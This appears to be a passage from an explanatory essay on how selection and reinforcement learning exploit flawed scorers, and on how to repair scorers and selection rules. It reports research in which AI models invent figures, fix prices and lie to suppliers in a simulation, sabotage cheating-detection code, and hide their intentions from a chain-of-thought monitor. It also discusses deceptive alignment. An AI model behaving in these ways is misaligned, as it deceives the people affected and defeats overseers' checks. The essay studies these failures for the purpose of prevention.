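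How much this matters depends on how people use KataGo. Professionals use it to analyse their games, where a blind spot in rare positions is a small defect. It would be a large one in a system that has to withstand people looking for weaknesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually easy to attack. But every opponent in KataGo's training was already trying to win, so one might have expected self-play to expose the problem.

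### Effects that the score doesn't count

KataGo's weakness shows up as a loss once someone finds it, but some harms of winning never appear in the score because they fall on people outside the contest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for such harms in three simulated markets. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for products, campaign speeches for candidates and social media posts about news articles.

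For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers each chose one. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the readers by playing characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the version that most readers chose. In a variant they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check for misconduct in the trained and untrained models' texts about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles.

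The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's share of wins against the untrained one, in percentage points above 50 percent. The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment in which each reader had only an age, sex, education, income and urban or rural home instead of a biography.

| Check | Model | Gain | Flagged texts, before and after | Relative change | Relative change, second audience |
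|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91%, 1.27% | +40% | +6% |
| | Llama | +5.9 | 2.28%, 2.60% | +14% | +47% |
| Elections: invented numbers | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70%, 7.23% | +27% | +8% |
| | Llama | +4.9 | 5.08%, 6.41% | +26% | +2% |
| Elections: populist language | Qwen | +3.0 | 26.69%, 29.87% | +12% | +22% |
| | Llama | +4.9 | 23.02%, 24.97% | +8.5% | +17% |
| Social media: invented numbers | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66%, 4.79% | +189% | +77% |
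| | Llama | +2.4 | 7.78%, 5.53% | −29% | −3% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.60%, 1.86% | +16% | −4% |
| | Llama | +2.4 | 0.98%, 1.37% | +40% | +2% |

Results on most of the checks got worse, but the relative changes make the effect look bigger than it is. Qwen's posts with invented figures rose 189 percent, from about 17 to about 49, which is hard to explain by chance. Llama's flagged sales pitches rose 14 percent, from about 23 to about 27, which could easily be chance. El and Zou's error margins come from running the checks three times, so they don't cover chance variation in the texts or the training. The paper's abstract also sets a 4.9 percent gain in votes beside a 22.3 percent rise in disinformation, although the first figure is from Llama and the second is from Qwen, trained with a different method.

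With the second audience, the trained models still won extra votes, but the harmful side effects were less consistent. Under the simpler training method, which used only the readers' choices, five of the ten rates rose and five fell. Populist language and misrepresentation increased with both audiences, and El and Zou consider those two effects robust.

The labels also need careful reading. The paper calls any number or quantity disinformation if it isn't in the source. One flagged post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but a harmless invented figure would also count. The populism check looks for charged phrases such as "take back", so it can flag a speech that contains nothing false.

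The gain in sales carries over to people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of pitches for 49 products, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2 percent of 925 choices. The checks flagged very few of its pitches, so this result doesn't mean that false claims persuaded them.

The rise in misconduct has to come from the training, not from an instruction to win, because the trained and untrained models had the same instructions, which also included staying faithful to the source. It is harder to tell whether competition caused the rise. During training the rival pitches were the model's own, and readers who rated one pitch at a time might well have rewarded the same claims. El and Zou also report no control model trained on pitches picked at random, so some of the change may be a side effect of fine-tuning. The most likely explanation for Qwen's posts is selection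 by an audience that couldn't check the facts, which would have this effect with or without a rival.

### Rivalry or the instruction to win

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) changed only the models' instructions, without training them. Four leading models of mid-2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a task over several rounds. In the contest version, the researchers also told them that the discussion was a zero-sum game with a single winner, that the task still came first, and that the platform would remove the loser. In some debates, another language model acted as a fair judge, scoring the proposals after each round and giving advice.

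Another model rated the debaters' language for boasting, inflammatory tone, attacks on others and flattery. The misconduct score below is the average of these four ratings.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Threat of removal | Threat and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hard factual questions: misconduct | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
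| Research proposals: misconduct | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays: misconduct | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Misconduct rose most where there was no correct answer. The essay debates also drifted off topic more often under the threat, in 81 percent of cases compared with 15 percent without it, although the debates on research proposals drifted less.

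The judge improved conduct on every task but halved accuracy on the factual questions. Ma and colleagues suspect that its comments made the debaters converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard questions need. The judge also gave marks for confidence and had no answer key, which probably contributed. A biased judge, which always praised the same debater, led to more flattery. Letting the debaters vote on the worst proposal calmed the debates, but the voting became nastier. By the third round on the essays, the scapegoating rating had risen from 0.08 to 0.42.

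Nothing in this experiment learned or reproduced, so the cause must be the wording of the instructions rather than selection. That wording combines rivalry, an instruction to win and a threat, and the researchers always added all three together. The threat may matter less than it seems. In the debates with voting, where the losers really did leave, the rating for boasting on the essays was 1.03, compared with 1.80 when this was only threatened. The voting may have caused that difference, though. Removing one sentence of the instructions at a time would settle the question with fairly little work.

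Vending-Bench, a simulation from the company Andon Labs, allows a better comparison because it has versions with and without rivals. A language model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with one another. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had talked its rivals into fixing prices and had sold stock at a steep mark-up to a rival that was running out. The score counts only money, so any profit from these tactics raised it.

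But the same model behaved dishonestly when it had no competitors. It misled suppliers to get better prices and promised a customer a refund that it never paid. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Price-fixing requires rivals, but the lying happened without them, so the instructions seem the more likely cause. Andon Labs also saw signs that the model had recognised the business as a simulation, so its conduct with real customers might differ.

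In 2009, Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller described a population of robots in Switzerland that evolved to hide information. The robots had no language, so instructions can't explain the behavior. They scored for time spent at a food source, and each could give off blue light that the others could see. At first they flashed at random. As successful robots gathered at the food, their light made that area the brightest in the arena, and other robots evolved to use the light to find the food. There wasn't room for everyone, so robots that gave off less light near the food then scored better, and the population evolved to hide its light.

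The robots never stopped flashing completely. As the light revealed less about the food, a robot gained less by hiding its light, until selection was too weak to remove the mutants that still flashed.

An earlier experiment by Floreano, Mitri, Keller and Stéphane Magnenat shows that competition was the cause. In 2007 they varied the breeding rule while the robots did much the same task. When groups consisted of near-identical robots, or when whole groups competed and bred together, the robots evolved signals that helped others find the food. When unrelated robots bred on their individual scores, they evolved misleading signals, and their groups did worse. Of the four studies, only this one isolates competition by changing who competes with whom.

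### Equal scores, different goals

Someone who watches the contest closely can see all these problems. Watching helps less if two candidates behave identically in the contest for different reasons. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and four co-authors pointed out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training may produce a system that itself pursues an objective, and that nothing guarantees this objective matches the one used in training. The two objectives only have to lead to the same behaviour in the situations that training covers.

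Price's equation shows why selection on score can't favor the intended goal over another goal that scores equally well. Let $z_i$ be 1 if candidate $i$ has the intended goal and 0 if it has another. If both kinds of candidate always score the same, they get the same number of copies, so the covariance of $z_i$ with the number of copies is zero. Selection then doesn't change the share of candidates with the intended goal, and the outcome depends on chance, mutation and which goal is easier to learn.

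The 2019 paper was theoretical. The best-known early demonstration came in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues circulated in 2021 and published in 2022. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

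The CoinRun agent kept its skill but applied it to the wrong goal, whereas KataGo's failure was a lack of skill at an unchanged goal. CoinRun also differs from CoastRunners, the boat game, because its reward was correct. The agent earned points by touching the coin, as the designers intended. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so reaching that end also meant touching the coin.

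Hubinger and his co-authors also described an extreme case they called deceptive alignment. A system with a different goal might perform well in training because it works out that its developers would change it if it performed poorly. More tests of the same kind wouldn't catch such a system if it could recognise them as tests. Ofria's digital organisms had no goals, but they also escaped detection by not replicating when they received the test's inputs.

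### When a learned exploit spreads

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that the reasons behind a win can affect behaviour far outside the contest. They gave a language model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be exploited. One exploit ended the test program early with an exit code that signals success.

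At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to passing programming tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned about how to appear well-behaved in about half of its responses. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

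One remedy, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in over 99 percent of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers think the model had learned from its earlier training on text that people who cheat tend to do other bad things too, so learning to cheat strengthened that whole pattern unless cheating was allowed.

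Models trained with permission to cheat did so about as often as models trained without it and earned similar rewards, but the two groups behaved very differently elsewhere. This is unusually direct evidence that a score can't separate candidates by their reasons. Giving permission also has an advantage over forbidding exploits one by one, because the developer doesn't have to know which exploit to expect. But it leaves the exploit in place, so the score still doesn't show whether the model can program.

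The result shows what can follow once a model has learned to cheat, but it is little evidence of how often models learn to cheat. The researchers supplied knowledge of the exploits and chose tasks where the exploits worked. EleutherAI's models, which had no such help, hardly learned to cheat.

### Wider contests and wins that carry over

A designer who knows what a contest fails to measure can often change the contest to measure it. Langosco's team found that the CoinRun agent did much better when they placed the coin at random in as few as 2 percent of the training levels. Under selection, the effect of such a small share depends on the rule for choosing parents. Suppose 1 percent of a population seeks the coin, and the rest run right and always miss a coin that has moved. If each candidate's number of copies is proportional to its score, the ratio of coin-seekers to the rest grows by a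 factor of $1/0.98$ per generation, and coin-seekers need about 230 generations to become a majority. In two-way tournaments with exact scores, they need seven generations. But a candidate that plays only ten levels has an 82 percent chance of never meeting a moved coin, so most tournaments would end in a tie.

Counting misconduct directly is harder. El and Zou suggest running their checks during training, and warn that no set of checks can cover every kind of misbehaviour. Suppose that an unsafe claim raises a post's chance of winning by 5 points, and that a check catches 60 percent of such claims. (When people labelled ten posts as encouraging harm, El and Zou's check found six.) A penalty $\lambda$ makes these claims unprofitable on average if

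$$0.6\,\lambda > 0.05$$

so a penalty of about 8 points would seem to be enough. But selection doesn't act on the average claim. The ones that the check misses carry no penalty at all, and they are the ones that would spread. El and Zou also suggest training on feedback from real people, who can draw on outside knowledge and might punish inventions that the simulated readers let through.

Many models trained by contest can also beat opponents they never trained against. KataGo learned almost entirely from games against itself, yet it can beat human professionals who play nothing like it. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for language models that compete to have their documents ranked first by a search engine. The models, all with fewer than ten billion parameters, rewrote short texts in answer to a query. A ranking program ordered the versions, and training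 made the model more likely to write the top one and less likely to write the bottom one. The trained models beat earlier ones that relied on prompts alone, including under ranking programs not used in their training.

Success in the new contests shows that the models had learned more than the quirks of one ranking program, but not that readers got better documents. Those contests also counted only rank, so a trick that works on several ranking programs would have succeeded there too. The self-play model that improved at mathematics after training on poker is stronger evidence of a useful gain, because the mathematics test measured a skill that people want for its own sake.

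## Repairing the scorer and the selection rule

A developer who finds an exploit can either repair the scorer or change how scores decide which candidates get copied. These repairs apply to a candidate in a fixed order, from the rules on what it may submit to the choice of parents.

### Before scoring

The simplest repair is to reject any candidate that hasn't produced what the task requires. A test for sorting can check that the output contains the same numbers as the input, which rules out GenProg's empty list. The evaluator for cache policies could have counted the entries that each policy kept. The best evidence for such checks comes from the logged runs that Oved's team examined, where every exploit occurred in a task whose scorer lacked these checks. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the checks may not be the only reason the other tasks had no exploits.

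These checks are easy to run, but someone has to think of them. They can also exclude legitimate solutions that nobody expected. A rule that a walking robot's feet must touch the ground would have seemed harmless, but it would have excluded the gait in which the robot walked on its elbows.

Limits on time and memory block candidates that win by using more than their share, but the limits fail if they measure the wrong resource. GenProg's sleeping programs satisfied a limit on processor time by using none, and a limit on elapsed time would have caught them. A tight limit also rejects slow programs that do the task well.

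Candidates that can write to the scorer's files can change their own results, as GenProg's file deletion and the Darwin Gödel Machine's missing log markers showed. Each candidate should run where it can't write to those files, and a separate process should collect its raw output and compute the score elsewhere. A missing file should count as a failure. Separating the scorer this way takes engineering work and can hinder honest work by a coding agent, which improves its program by running tests and reading the errors.

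Isolating agents from each other doesn't necessarily protect the scorer from them. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes Vesper, a system in which coding agents evolve programs. Each agent gets its own working copy of the files, so agents running in parallel can't overwrite each other's work. But the initial copy contains the evaluation code as well as the program to improve.

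Fresh random inputs block candidates that rely on a pattern in the test, such as food and poison that always alternate. They also add noise, because a candidate that draws easy inputs scores higher by luck. Giving every candidate in a round the same fresh inputs removes most of this noise. Random inputs don't stop an exploit that works on any input. Ofria's organisms also got past them by varying their own behaviour, until he tracked each line of descent.

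### During scoring

A score made of several measures is harder to exploit if a gain on one can't make up for failure on another. Suppose three measures normally run from 0 to 1, and a bug lets a candidate reach 10 on one of them while it scores 0 on the others. The candidate wins if the scorer adds the three measures, but comes last if the scorer takes the lowest. Taking the lowest also gives a bad score to a good candidate with one weak point.

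Extra checks help most when they fail independently. If three checks each miss 10 percent of exploits, and their misses are independent, only 0.1 percent of exploits get past all three. But if all three read the same files, a candidate that deletes those files may defeat them all.

A scorer can also check how a candidate reached its result. Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, gives language-model agents errands on a simulated smartphone with email, a calendar and other apps. Its verifier compares every action that changes something with a list of correct actions written by people (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). It requires an exact match where only one value is right, such as which email the agent answered. For free text, a language model judges whether the agent's message is equivalent to the correct one. The verifier also checks the order of the actions and, in some tasks, their timing.

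When the team used this verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent found a weakness in the search tasks. Only one action was checked in these tasks, the message with the answer, so the verdict depended almost entirely on the language-model judge. The agent learned to fill its message with what looked like increasingly complex program code. The judge accepted one such message even though it contained no meaningful information. The team added a task-independent check on the message's style and reports that this stopped the exploit in later experiments.

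Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier on 450 runs that people had labelled as successes or failures. It agreed with the labels 98 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a language model judge that assessed the whole run at once. The reported precision and recall imply that the verifier accepted one or two of about 300 failed runs, while the judge accepted about a hundred. But the runs came from trying various models on the benchmark, none of which was being trained against the verifier. They show that the verifier rarely makes mistakes on ordinary attempts, but they are little evidence about how it handles attempts that training has shaped to fool it.

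To check the method, people had to write out the correct actions for 800 scenarios, and the verifier rejects some solutions that a user might accept. For example, an agent fails the task if it sends the right message through a different messaging app from the one on the list.

### Answers that pass without a general rule

A verifier can also be too weak because it checks an answer only on the examples in the question. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a rule that explains the difference. A proper answer might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name. A verifier that only checks whether the answer sorts the given trains correctly will accept the list.

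The team exposed these lists by renaming the trains and cars and checking the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of old names doesn't. The table shows results for the 250 tasks in the hardest of four groups. The last column adds the genuine solutions to the lists, which gives the score the weaker verifier would have given.

| Model | Solved with a general rule | Listed the answers | Score under the weak verifier |
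|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 of 250 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 of 250 | 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 of 250 | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | None | 1% |

The weak verifier would have ranked GPT-5 nano, the worst of the three GPT-5 models at this task, as the best. Across all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini listed no answers at low reasoning effort and more than 80 at high effort.

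Helff and colleagues attribute the lists to reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. None of the eight models they classed as lacking this training produced any lists. But they had to presume how the closed models were trained, and two of the three open models that did have this training produced no lists either. The third, OLMo-3.1 32B, had more of this training than its predecessor and listed answers in 13 tasks.

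Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model for about 500 steps, one on the weak verifier and the other on the version with renaming. In the run on the weak verifier, the two verifiers' scores rose together until about step 250. The weak verifier's score then kept rising while the other levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

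Renaming is one of the most worthwhile repairs because it takes almost no effort, but it catches only answers that depend on names. A model could list each eastbound train by its full description (a red car, then a short blue one, and so on), and that list would survive the renaming without being any more general. Checking the form of the answer would be even weaker, because GPT-5 sometimes wrote its list in the syntax of a rule. Helff and colleagues suspect pressure to conceal the exploit, but a simpler explanation is that the model used that syntax because the question asked for a rule.

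### After scoring

A held-out test shows whether a winner has only fitted the cases used to choose it, but a test with the same flaw as the scorer can't expose an exploit of that flaw. GenProg's empty list, for example, would pass any number of new sorting tests that check only the order. The most useful held-out tests measure the result differently from the scorer, as the recalculation with exact fractions did for matrix multiplication.

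Held-out tests also become less reliable with reuse. A developer who tries many variants and keeps the one that does best on the test is selecting on it, so that variant's score will be too high, for the same reason that the best-scoring of 27 identical chatbots looks better than it is.

People can inspect the winners, or even choose the parents of the next generation themselves. Lehman recommends studying the second approach, called interactive evolution, but notes that people tire of the monotonous work. A model trained to predict their choices would save effort, but it would be another proxy. Quick inspection can also be exploited. A cleaning robot that needs a person's approval after a glance at the room might hide the mess under a rug.

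In Vesper, a second agent reads each program's code after it is scored and decides whether the program solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Programs it flags as exploits can't become parents. Ishibashi and colleagues tested the system on packing 26 circles into a square of side 1, where the score is the sum of the radii. They ran each setting twice. OpenAI's gpt-5.2-codex wrote the programs in some settings and the cheaper gpt-5.1-codex-mini wrote them in others. The cheaper model did all the inspecting.

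The inspector flagged on average 7.8 percent of the stronger model's programs in one setting and 16.6 percent in another, where agents could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It flagged none of the weaker model's. The paper gives no detection rate or error rate for the inspector, so nobody can tell how many exploits it missed or how many honest programs it removed. The difference between the two models is probably real, because without the inspector the stronger model's best recorded score was over ten billion, while the weaker model's was a believable 2.636.

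A score of ten billion doesn't need an inspector. The circles can't cover more than the whole square, so

$$\pi \sum_i r_i^2 \le 1 \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \sum_i r_i \le \sqrt{26/\pi} \approx 2.88$$

When the team ran Vesper without the inspector, they discarded scores above 3 before reporting the best. The stronger model's best valid score was then 2.63599. With the inspector, it was the same without the database and 2.63110 with the database. The paper says that detection improved the stronger model's results, but its best valid score was no higher with the inspector. Inspection also used part of the budget, so the search produced about a quarter fewer programs. An inspector might well be worth using on a task where false scores look plausible, such as the cache policy task, where a person had to explain a perfect-looking 95.6.

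### When a check takes part in selection

Once a check decides which candidates can become parents, it becomes part of the proxy. Selection then favours any candidate that scores high and passes the check, whether by legitimate means or not.

Suppose that 1 percent of candidates exploit the scorer, and that the check misses 10 percent of them and never flags an honest candidate. The share of exploiters among the survivors is

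$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.1}{0.01 \times 0.1 + 0.99} \approx 0.10\%$$

The check has cut exploiters from one in 100 to about one in 1,000. Suppose that exploiters always score highest, and that each round keeps the top 10 percent of survivors and makes ten copies of each. The share of exploiters in later rounds then depends on why the check missed the ones that remain.

| Share of exploiters | No check | The check always misses the same kind of exploit | The check misses 10% at random each time |
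|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| After 1 round | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| After 2 rounds | 100% | 10% | 1% |
| After 3 rounds | 100% | 100% | 1% |

If the check misses an exploit because of how its code looks, it will miss the copies too. A check that catches 90 percent of exploiters then delays the takeover by only one round. If the misses are random, every copy faces a new 90 percent chance of removal. The tenfold advantage from copying only slightly outweighs these losses, so the exploiters' share still grows, but they need 110 rounds to take over.

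In general, with random misses, a rare exploit spreads only if

$$g \times m > 1$$

where $g$ is the factor by which selection multiplies the exploiters in a round and $m$ is the fraction that the check misses. In a two-way tournament $g$ is about 2, so the same check would cut the exploiters to a fifth in every round. For inherited exploits that a fixed program or a consistent reader overlooks, $m$ soon becomes 1 and no amount of repetition helps.

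If the check also flagged 5 percent of honest candidates, about 85 percent of the candidates it removed would be honest, because honest candidates far outnumber the others.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a check that failed in this way. A language model used as a monitor caught much of a coding model's cheating by reading the reasoning that the coding model wrote before it acted. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained for long enough, the coding model still cheated but no longer wrote down its intention. A developer therefore needs at least one check whose results never affect which candidates survive. Such a check can't block a bad candidate, but its reports remain useful.

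### Patching as a repeated game

Patching one exploit may lead to another that also needs a patch. Lehman notes this, and the organisers of the tournaments Eurisko entered and KataGo's developers found the same.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, automated this cycle. They built 72 simulated settings in which a language model earns points under written rules, many of them simplified from real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. Each round went as follows:

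1. The model reads the rules, the scoring criteria and every patch so far, and writes several plans in ordinary language.
2. Another language model simulates the plans and scores the outcomes. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the plans that ranked highest more likely.
4. Each successful loophole leads to a new patch in the rules.

Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. The main experiments lasted ten rounds, but the team extended five settings to 100, and the model kept finding new loopholes, with totals of 12 to 65 per setting. The patches often blocked a particular wording or a visible way of scoring, so some later plans reworded the old mechanism to comply with the new rule.

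The patches still tended to make exploits less rewarding over time, although new ones kept appearing. Three of the five settings reached their highest score within the first 12 rounds, and in four of the five, no plan passed the patches in the final round. No human experts wrote patches in the study, and people who understood the mechanism might have closed more loopholes at once. Language models also did the simulating and judging, so a few of the loopholes may exist only in the simulation.

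The team also multiplied the penalties for violations by 20, which delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many of the historical loopholes the model eventually found. When asked to criticise its own plans, the model flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes on average.

A developer can estimate how far patching has progressed by counting the rounds since the last new exploit. If each round has a probability $p$ of turning up another exploit, the probability of 100 rounds without one is $(1-p)^{100}$, which is below 5 percent when $p$ is above about 3 percent. A run of 100 such rounds therefore suggests that $p$ is under about 3 percent. This estimate applies only to the same search. A stronger model or a larger population may find exploits that the old one never reached, so the developer has to restart the count after such a change.

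### Choosing parents by separate tests

The remaining repairs leave the scorer as it is and change who gets copied. (Opponent archives and diversity methods, described earlier, belong here too.)

Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012, never adds the test results together. To choose each parent, the algorithm does the following:

1. Put the test cases in random order.
2. Keep only the candidates that do best on the first case.
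3. Among those, keep only the ones that do best on the next case, and continue until one candidate remains or the cases run out.
4. If several remain, pick one at random.

Suppose a bug gives a candidate a million points on one of ten tests, and correctly scored candidates beat it on the other nine. Selection by total score picks it every time. Under lexicase selection, it becomes a parent only when the faulty test comes first, which happens one time in ten, however large the false score is.

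Lexicase selection caps the exploit but doesn't remove it. From the first generation on, exploiters will supply about 10 percent of the parents, even if they began as one candidate in 1,000. If the exploit works on every test, as deleting the answer files did, lexicase selection doesn't cap it.

The main evidence for lexicase selection concerns ordinary problem-solving. In 2015, Thomas Helmuth and Spector published a set of 29 introductory programming problems, and lexicase selection generally found working programs for them more often than tournament selection did. That is a good reason to use it when a task has many separate tests, but it isn't evidence that lexicase selection reduces exploits. I would expect it to do that only when the exploit is confined to a few tests.

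Multi-objective selection compares candidates on several measures without combining them into one score. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, and the algorithm favours candidates that no other candidate dominates. This preserves different compromises, such as a fast robot that uses a lot of energy and a slow one that uses little. It also preserves candidates that exploit a flaw in the scorer, because a candidate with an impossibly good score on one measure can't be dominated, however badly it does on the rest.

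Selection weakens as the designer adds measures. Among 100 random candidates with independent scores, about five are undominated on two measures and about 14 on three. Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2019), in *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)*, point out that the method leaves the user to choose among the undominated candidates. This helps if the user examines them, since an absurd candidate at one extreme is easy to see. Sipper and colleagues also warn that even when there are several measures, all of them may be wrong.

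Their own proposal is to evolve the scoring rules together with the candidates. They tested it on robots in a maze where ordinary selection for nearness to the goal got stuck. Each rule in a second population gave its own weights to nearness and novelty, and each robot received the highest score that any rule gave it. The robots reached the goal about as reliably as with novelty search. This method helps when a score leads the search into a dead end, but it would also help a robot with an exploit, which would need a high score from only one rule.

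### Weaker selection and early stopping

Weaker selection gives a check more time to catch exploiters. Keeping the top half of the population instead of the top tenth reduces $g$ from 10 to 2, so a check with random misses can let through nearly half of the exploiters and still keep them from spreading. But each round also brings less than half the improvement, because the top half of a normal distribution averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.755 for the top tenth.

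Liu and colleagues tested several ways of restraining the model in three of their settings. Without restraint, it rediscovered 70 percent of the historical loopholes on average. The strongest restraint, which made the model's plans less varied, lowered this to 57 percent. Penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour left the figure between 67 and 73 percent. If each setting had ten known loopholes, as the figures suggest, the largest drop was from 21 to 17 out of 30, which could partly be chance. The restraints slowed the search in places, but the exploits still earned the most reward.

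Early stopping relies on the fact that optimizing for a proxy often improves real performance before harming it. This method has better experimental support, including the curves Gao's team measured. In the train experiment, stopping at about step 250 would have avoided most of the damage from the weak verifier.

To know when to stop, the developer needs a more accurate measure than the one used for training. If that measure takes little work, as renaming trains does, it makes more sense to train on it from the start. Early stopping is more useful when the accurate measure takes a lot of work. Someone who checks the model every 50 steps of a 500-step run needs only ten evaluations, perhaps by people, while training on the same measure would need thousands. Early stopping doesn't help with exploits that appear early, like the loopholes that Liu's model found in its first few rounds.

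### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in a 2016 paper as an alternative to choosing whatever scores highest. Her example, in the abstract that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reprints, is a system that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked.)

Quantilization starts from a base distribution, an ordinary way of producing actions, such as imitating people. The forum post *when to use quantilization* defines a $q$-quantilizer as an agent that picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of that distribution, ranked by the explicit score. With $q = 0.1$, it takes a random action from the best tenth.

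The bound on harm follows from a short calculation. Let $\gamma(a)$ be the probability of action $a$ under the base distribution. Restricting the choice to the top fraction $q$ can multiply that probability by at most $1/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative, the expected harm is therefore

$$\mathrm{E}_q[c] \le \frac{\mathrm{E}_\gamma[c]}{q}$$

If ordinary actions cause a disaster one time in 10,000, an action chosen at random from the top-scoring tenth will cause one at most one time in 1,000. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the disaster is. Always picking the single best action has no such limit, because even a very rare disaster becomes certain if the action that causes it scores highest.

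The earlier example of a rare exploit, which one candidate in 1,000 has, shows what the method costs.

| Choose at random from | Chance of picking an exploiter | Average skill of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 0.1% | 0 |
| The top 10% | 1% | 1.7 |
| The top 1% | 10% | 2.4 |
| The top 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

Choosing from the top 1 percent beats taking the top scorer of 10,000, whose skill averages only 1.5. But a designer who didn't know how common the exploit was could easily set the cutoff at 0.1 percent and select only exploiters.

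The bound gives very little protection if the base distribution is already harmful. The forum post argues for basing the distribution on human behaviour because a teacher may forget to penalise some failures but ought not to overlook the mistakes that teachers often make themselves.

The bound also applies to only one round of selection. Keeping the top tenth of a population and copying it is the same as quantilising with $q = 0.1$, but breeding then uses the result as the base for the next round. After $n$ rounds, the bound is $1/q^n$ times the original harm, which is why exploiters that began as one candidate in 1,000 could take over in three rounds. A designer who wants to keep the protection has to select from the original distribution each time.

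*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that sees false rewards in some states of its environment. In the simplest case, the agent picks one state at random from the $m$ states where it sees a reward of at least $\delta$, and stays there. If $k$ of those states are false and really worth nothing, its expected true reward per step is at least

$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right)\delta$$

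With 100 such states, five of them false, and $\delta = 0.9$, this comes to 0.855. An agent that looks for the highest visible reward might settle in one of the five false states and earn nothing. The bound is much weaker if the agent can't stay in a high-reward state and has to spend most of its time travelling, because $\delta$ must then be close to zero.

These are proofs, so they hold even for exploits that nobody has thought of. Early stopping relies on training curves, which can't provide that guarantee. But the designer still has to estimate how much harm the base distribution does, and for rare disasters that may take more trials than anyone can run.
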